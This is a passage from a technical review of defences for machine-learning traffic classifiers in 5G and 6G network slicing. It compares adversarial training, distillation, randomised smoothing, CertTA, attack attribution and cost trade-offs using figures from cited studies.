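Here E is the average over training records x with labels y, and Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training, so researchers call this a min-max problem.

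For a linear model, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. A change of at most ε to each input can lower the correct class's score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example from the background section, with 256 weights of size 0.1 and ε at 0.02, that is 0.512. Adversarial training therefore treats a record with a score of 0.3 as an error, even though the model labels the unaltered record correctly. Training can fix the error by raising the record's score or by shrinking weights on inputs that carry little information. Deep networks have no such formula, so training approximates the maximum with FGSM or PGD.

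Campos, Chabi and Balieiro, in *A Robustness and Computational Efficiency Evaluation Pipeline for Machine Learning-based Traffic Classification*, applied this method to 5G slicing data in 2026. One training batch goes through these steps:

1. The program takes 256 records and scales each feature to a common range.
2. It holds the weights fixed and uses FGSM or PGD to find a change that raises the loss on each record.
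3. It cancels changes to features that the attacker supposedly cannot control, and clips the others to the range found in the training data. It does part of this in the original units, so that limits on bytes or packet counts keep their meaning.
4. It computes the loss on a half-and-half mix of clean and altered records, all with their original labels, and updates the weights.
5. It discards the altered records. The weights are now different, so the next batch needs a fresh attack.

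### A 5G dataset with benign and malicious labels

After cleaning, the dataset has 14,456 records with 74 features each. Its labels are "benign" and "malicious", so the model detects intrusions and does not assign slices. One of its inputs is a previously predicted slice, which the attacker is not allowed to change. The experiment therefore does not test an attacker who first misleads the slice classifier and so gives the detector a false input.

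Campos and colleagues ranked the features by how informative they were about the label and how much they contributed to the data's variance, and kept the top 30. A neural network with 256 hidden units reached an accuracy of 0.9938, but they chose one with 32 units, which reached 0.9907 and trained in a third less time.

The attacks on this smaller network used ε from 0 to 0.3, measured in standard deviations of a feature. At the strongest settings, accuracy fell below 0.5 without a defence, while the adversarially trained models stayed above 0.6. The defended models remained robust until about ε = 0.15. The paper's conclusion gives this limit as ε = 1.5, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, since that is five times the largest value tested.

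| Training method | Training time | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.33 s | 1 |
| FGSM | 17.97 s | 5.4 times |
| A variant labelled FGSMR | 21.53 s | 6.5 times |
| PGD | 71.43 s | 21 times |

The longest run took just over a minute on a desktop computer. The same proportional increase would matter more for a large model, turning a day of ordinary training into three weeks. Classification should take no longer than before, because the network is the same size.

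The list of protected features makes the attacks look more realistic than they are. The attacker is allowed to change the remote machine's initial TCP sequence number, which a phone does not choose. The dataset sets this number to −1 for flows that do not use TCP, so raising it can give a non-TCP flow a TCP sequence number. Some of the altered records may therefore match no possible traffic. Campos and colleagues tested the defended models only with FGSM and PGD, the kinds of attack used to train them.

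### Larger gains on raw bytes

Chehade, Ragusa and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Traffic Classification under Resource Constraints*, report a larger benefit for classifiers small enough to run on cheap network equipment. Their dataset contains 734,168 flows from ten ordinary applications and ten families of malware. One model takes the first 784 bytes of a flow as input, and the other takes ten packets of 1,000 bytes each.

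The researchers trained each model normally, then trained it for 100 more passes through the data, with half of each batch clean and half attacked using FGSM at ε = 0.1. The table gives accuracy before and after this extra training.

| Test | 784 bytes, before | 784 bytes, after | Ten packets, before | Ten packets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean traffic | 99.60% | 98.98% | 99.18% | 98.71% |
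| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 90.03% | 96.55% | 27.26% | 94.07% |
| PGD, ε = 0.10 | 74.78% | 93.20% | 23.01% | 84.37% |
| PGD, ε = 0.20 | 48.69% | 78.27% | 20.73% | 59.72% |

The model with 10,000 inputs was far easier to mislead than the one with 784, as expected from the linear example, although the two networks also differ in design. Training at ε = 0.1 helped against PGD at ε = 0.2, but the remaining errors grew quickly.

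PGD may not have found the strongest attack. It took ten steps of size ε/10, so a byte could reach its limit only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step. The attack also altered packet contents directly. On the usual 0–255 scale, ε = 0.1 lets it change every payload byte by up to about 25, which would make an encrypted message unreadable. The results are good evidence that small models can learn to resist bounded changes, but weaker evidence that they can resist changes that keep the traffic working.

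### Training on traffic that obeys the rules

Training can also restrict the inner maximum to plausible traffic. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Security Analysis of IoT Traffic Classification Systems Under Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, define the allowed changes as

Δ(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and C(x, δ) = 1 },

where C equals 1 only if the altered record respects packet sizes, header rules and normal timing. Their training adds the loss on clean records to a weighted loss on attacked ones, with a penalty for outputs that change sharply when the input changes slightly.

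On traffic from Internet of Things devices, one set of results shows accuracy at ε = 0.10 of 29.4% with no defence, 52.1% with ordinary adversarial training and 70.6% with constrained adversarial training. A later comparison in the same paper gives 84.3% for ordinary training and 90.6% for constrained training. Adding constraints therefore improved accuracy by either 18.5 or 6.3 percentage points, and the abstract reports both the 70.6% and the 90.6% without explaining the difference. The comparison also favours constrained training because the test attacks followed the same constraints as its training attacks.

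For adversarial training, an operator needs traffic that its own users could send. In *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, Jin and Apostolaki generate such traffic for different kinds of attacker. An operator can use this traffic to test and strengthen a classifier. Wu and colleagues, whose system shapes live traffic, conclude however that adversarial retraining alone is an incomplete defence. They suggest using features that are harder to alter by padding or delay, such as the order of packet directions, and actively probing suspicious connections.

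### Distillation and missing gradients

Defensive distillation, described earlier for the O-RAN interference classifiers, can make a model look robust by hiding its gradient. In the original method, the student network trains at the same high temperature T as the teacher and then runs at T = 1. If T is 100 and the student learns to give two classes probabilities of 98% and 2%, their scores must differ by 100 × ln(0.98/0.02) = 389.

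At T = 1, that gap gives the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss also becomes zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged and the model appears immune, even though the boundary between the classes may be as close to the input as before. An attacker can obtain a nonzero gradient by dividing the scores by 100 before computing the loss, or by working with the scores directly, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does.

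The O-RAN version trains its student at T = 1, so this numerical effect may not explain its good results. Testing this would require an attack designed for the distilled model. On flow records, where random padding needed no gradient, distillation stopped neither evasion nor poisoning.

### Removing what the attacker controls

Removing a feature guarantees protection against changes to it, but the classifier loses whatever the feature contributed. In the experiments described earlier, this loss was about one percentage point for the channel-quality model and 33 points for DeepSlice.

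Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found the same conflict in packet classifiers. Randomising port numbers misled a model that relied heavily on them, but a model that used only packet contents was much less accurate.

Campos and colleagues selected features for their predictive value. An operator worried about attacks could also rank features by who controls them, and choose a less informative measurement taken by the base station over a more informative one reported by the phone. This would inevitably reduce accuracy somewhat. The ranking is also complicated because changing one feature can affect others. For example, padding a packet also changes its transmission time and the length of the queue.

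### Rejecting unusual inputs

A detector can reject inputs that resemble none of the training data. Li and Zhang's detector rejected 92.1% of adversarial traffic and 3.8% of benign traffic. Their other figures imply that 35% to 40% of the test traffic was adversarial, and at that proportion 94% of the rejections were correct.

As with the detectors for forged traffic and rogue cells, most rejections would be false alarms on a real network, where attacks are rare. If one flow in 1,000 were adversarial, only one in 42 rejected flows would be adversarial. An operator could tolerate this error rate if rejection meant keeping a device on its current slice for a few seconds, but not if it meant cutting off the connection.

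### A guarantee within a radius

Randomised smoothing offers a proof instead of a test result. *Cert-SSB* (2025), a paper on backdoor defence, summarises the principle: adding random noise to an input can keep its classification the same throughout a defined region. The smoothed classifier g labels many noisy copies of x and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c that maximises the probability of f(x + η) = c

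The noise η follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every input. If the base classifier f gives the winning class with probability p, and p is above one half, no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed label. R is the certified radius. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The guarantee holds because moving x slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one and p cannot fall far.

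If a classifier's inputs run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.1 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius R is 0.128. For TRACTOR's longest window, which has 1,088 numbers, that radius would cover a change of 0.128 to one number, or of 0.128/√1,088 ≈ 0.004 to all of them. Raising σ to 0.5 would make the radius five times larger if p stayed at 0.9, but p would probably fall because noise that strong would obscure many measurements.

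The operator has to estimate p from samples. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p exceeds 93.3%, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius rises to about 2.5σ. TRACTOR's transformer is reported to take 1.5 milliseconds per window on an ordinary processor, so classifying 1,000 copies one after another would take 1.5 seconds, while a new label is due every 250 milliseconds. A graphics processor could classify many copies at once.

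The certificate guarantees a stable label, but that label may be wrong. It does not cover poisoned training data, or modest changes to traffic that change the input by more than the certified radius. Padding 30 packets by 300 bytes each, on a scale where 1,500 bytes equals 1, changes each entry by 0.2. The total change has a Euclidean length of 1.1, more than eight times the radius above. Inserting one packet can change the input even more. If a flow alternates between packets of 100 and 1,400 bytes, an extra packet at the start shifts all the others by one place, which over 100 packets produces a change of length about 8.7.

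*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends smoothing to padding, delays and dummy packets. It accounts for these changes when generating the noisy copies, and derives a region of combined changes within which the label is guaranteed to stay the same. It works with different model designs and representations of a flow. Yan and colleagues tested it on six traffic-analysis models, two datasets and three categories of attack, and report much stronger guarantees than earlier methods gave.

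The published software, *USENIX Security'25 CertTA* (2025), lists the datasets as CICDOH20, which contains encrypted web-address lookups, and TIISSRC23, an intrusion-detection dataset. Neither has slice labels. A slice operator would need to know how many real flows the method could certify against as much padding as a subscriber could practically add before relying on it.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

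An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If a detector gives each input an anomaly score D, the attacker can look for a change that maximises

L(f(x + δ), y) − c · D(x + δ),

where c sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. Suppose an ordinary attack misleads the classifier 90% of the time and the detector catches 92% of those attempts. The attack then succeeds 7% of the time. A gentler attack might mislead the classifier only 50% of the time but escape detection in 80% of those cases, for a success rate of 40%. A test with only the ordinary attack would miss most of the danger.

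An attacker can adapt to a defence that adds random noise by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. If a defence includes a step with no gradient, such as rounding or packet parsing, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation while computing the attack.

Some published results show signs of a weak attack. For example, the attack on intrusion detection did less damage as its budget grew. PGD with enough steps should do at least as much damage as FGSM at the same ε, and perturbations computed on another model should not do more damage than ones computed on the target itself. An evaluator should also raise the budget until the attack can replace the entire input. If accuracy remains high even then, the attack is failing for a reason unrelated to robustness.

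Defences that work against FGSM and PGD may still fail against attacks that don't use gradients and that change the input in a different way. The models in Campos et al. and Chehade et al. learned to tolerate small changes to values at fixed input positions. Inserting packets would move values to other positions, and neither study tested this.

### Tracing an attack across slices

*Certified Causal Attribution for Real-Time Attack Forensics in 6G Network Slicing* (Quan and Pathirana, preprint, May 2026) describes DA-GC, a method for identifying which slice is overloading shared equipment. DA-GC could help contain the harm that follows a classifier's wrong decision, but it does not protect the classifier itself.

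The method starts from Granger causality, which asks whether past activity in slice X helps to predict slice Y better than Y's own past does. Two slices that share a processor can rise and fall together even if neither affects the other, so DA-GC also includes the use of shared resources:

Y now = (past Y) + (past X) + (current resource use) + error

If past values of X still improve the prediction of Y, X may be influencing Y. DA-GC combines the strength of this evidence with a score for how heavily the two slices compete for resources, then searches for the most likely attack path.

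In one example, malware entered a slice for connected sensors. After 2.1 seconds it began mining cryptocurrency and raised processor use from 15% to 87%. By 5.2 seconds, delay in a URLLC slice had risen from 12 to 48 milliseconds, and an emergency shutdown followed 1.5 seconds later. DA-GC reconstructed this chain of events in 73 milliseconds of computing time, but it needs two seconds of observations before it can start.

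On an emulated network with 15 slices and 1,100 attacks, the method was 89.2% accurate and took 87 milliseconds, compared with 81.3% and 234 milliseconds for the best alternative. False links made up 12.4% of the causal links it reported, and 21.4% in simulations where an attacker falsified all three resource measurements across their full range. If an operator automatically isolated every slice the method flagged, these errors would cut off innocent users.

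The preprint also claims that an attacker who falsifies one resource must change its value by about 95% of its range to alter an attribution. With the published values, however, the formula in its theorem gives only 24% (0.67 × 0.21 / (4 × 0.33 × 0.45) = 0.24). A different version of the inequality, in the proof, gives 95%. Until Quan and Pathirana resolve the discrepancy, the measured error rates are a better guide than the certificate.

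### Safeguards around the classifier

Authenticating KPMs would stop an intruder from altering them unnoticed. The base station can attach a cryptographic code to each report, and the xApp can check it just before classification, which protects the report both on the link and in the database. The code must also cover a time or sequence number, or a malicious xApp could replace a new report with an old one. The code cannot show that a phone has misreported its channel quality or that a rogue cell has signed false data. Detecting either requires an independent measurement, such as the number of retransmissions or reports from neighbouring cells.

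Tighter xApp permissions address the stored-data attack more directly. They can stop an xApp that only reads measurements from overwriting them, or one that monitors interference from changing a device's slice, since these xApps don't need that access. These limits work regardless of what the intruder knows about the model. The processing service still needs permission to write the data, so it remains a point of failure.

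The network can also check each label against the subscription by picking the most probable class among the slices the device may use. A sensor with access only to the mMTC slice then gains nothing by imitating a video call. Limits on each subscriber's data rate and number of high-priority requests would also restrict flooding and padding. Neither measure corrects a wrong choice between two slices that the subscriber has paid for.

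The network needs a default for traffic that the classifier labels with low confidence. Choosing the most demanding plausible slice protects a genuine URLLC user, but it also lets an attacker obtain that slice by making ordinary traffic look ambiguous. Keeping the device on its current slice, or using the phone's routing rules within its subscription, gives the attacker less to gain. A confidence threshold catches only uncertain inputs, and PGD can get past it because it continues to raise the loss after the label has changed, which can make the model confident in a wrong answer.

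The network could also wait for several matching labels before moving a device. TRACTOR would produce eight labels in two seconds, but they would not be independent, because its window is sixteen seconds long and one false report can affect 64 successive labels. To ensure that no single report influenced all eight, the network would have to wait for the window to refill completely, which is a long time for a short call.

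### The defences compared

The last four rows of the table rest on how the systems work, not on experiments with a slice classifier under attack.

| Defence | Attacker it can stop | Evidence | Cost or main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | One who makes changes like those in training | Campos and colleagues: above 0.6 instead of below 0.5; Chehade and colleagues: 93.2% instead of 74.8% | 5 to 21 times the training time in one study; slightly lower clean accuracy in the other |
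| Protocol-constrained training | One whose traffic must remain valid | Li and Zhang: better than ordinary adversarial training, by 6 or 18 points | Rules for each protocol; conflicting results |
| Two-step adversarial training | A radio attacker using a familiar method | Simulated modulation signals | More errors on clean signals |
| Distillation | One who follows the ordinary gradient | Worked on O-RAN interference data, failed on flow records | Second training run; adaptive attacks untested |
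| Feature removal | One who controls only the removed features | Stopped attacks on channel-quality and slice models | 1 to 33 points of clean accuracy |
| Input rejection | One whose inputs look unusual | Li and Zhang: caught 92.1%; MARRS: caught every false window in one simulation | False alarms; adaptive attacks untested |
| Randomised smoothing | Anyone who stays within the radius | Mathematical proof | Many classifications per decision; small radius |
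| CertTA | One who pads, delays or inserts packets within limits | Yan and colleagues: six models, two datasets | No test on slice labels |
| Defences of the allocation agent | A jammer | Simulations with mixed results | Spare radio capacity; slower learning |
| Attack attribution | One spreading harm between slices | Quan and Pathirana: 89.2% on an emulated network | Acts after the attack begins; 12.4% of links false |
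| Authenticated measurements | One who alters reports in transit or storage | Design of the system | Key management; no help if the source lies |
| xApp permissions | A malicious xApp | Design of the system | Careful configuration |
| Subscription check | A device seeking a forbidden slice | Standard 5G procedure | Does not separate permitted slices |
| Safe default | One who produces uncertain labels | Design of the system | Slower or less suitable slice changes |

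### Deciding what to pay for

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G* (Sanon, Sant and Schotten, 2025), a feasibility analysis, argues that operators should not defend against every attack. It measures risk as an attack's probability times its cost, and classifies attacks as realistic, unlikely, too expensive for the attacker, or preventable with simpler measures such as query limits.

In the analysis's break-even example, a model is 95% accurate on clean inputs, but 1% of its inputs are adversarial and it gets all of those wrong. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 95% = 94.05%. A robust model that is equally accurate on clean and adversarial inputs must reach at least 94.05% to be worth using, so it can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of clean accuracy.

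That calculation weights every error equally. If an error on an adversarial input does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the same method gives a break-even accuracy of 79%. The harm from a wrong URLLC decision may therefore matter more to the choice than the frequency of attacks.

With the defence, Chehade and colleagues' 784-byte model lost 0.62 points on clean traffic and gained 18.42 points under PGD at ε = 0.10. These figures imply that, if errors on clean and attacked traffic are equally harmful, the defence reduces total harm when more than about 3.3% of flows are attacks of that strength. The threshold for their ten-packet model is 0.8%. If errors under attack are 20 times as harmful, the threshold for the 784-byte model falls to 0.17%.

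Sanon and colleagues also cite estimates that robust models take 100 to 1,000 times as many resources to train as conventional ones. Campos and colleagues found a far smaller increase in their experiment, so these estimates are not a good reason for an operator with a small traffic classifier to reject adversarial training.

The paper's ranking of individual attacks is less convincing. It reports no measurements to support the ranking, and it calls FGSM realistic because the attack is fast and needs little computation. But FGSM needs the model's gradient, and the paper describes attacks with full access to the model as the least practical. It rejects DeepFool partly because that attack needs model access. The difficulty of getting the model usually matters more than the computation needed to run the attack.

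If defences are instead ranked by how much access an attacker needs, subscription limits and tests with realistic traffic come first, because anyone with a subscription can pad traffic or send excessive requests. Restricting what xApps can write is also worth doing early, because it takes few resources and protects every application that shares the database. Adversarial training is useful once the operator has a realistic attack to train against. Certified methods suit decisions where failure would be expensive enough to justify the extra computation.

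Official guidance supports this mix of measures but leaves the details to the operator. NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (mathematically proving properties of a model) as the defences against evasion that have held up best, but warns that they reduce accuracy or require heavy computation. The NSA and CISA guidance on slicing concentrates on the surrounding network. It recommends continuous monitoring and zero-trust design, in which no component is trusted merely because it is inside the network.

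Sanon and colleagues cite the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as reasons for operators to take AI risks seriously. The AI Act will require appropriate measures against poisoned data and adversarial inputs for systems it classes as high-risk. A slice classifier may fall into that class depending on its role, for example if it is a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. The NIST framework is voluntary, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. None of the three sets a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy for a traffic classifier, so operators must choose and justify both.
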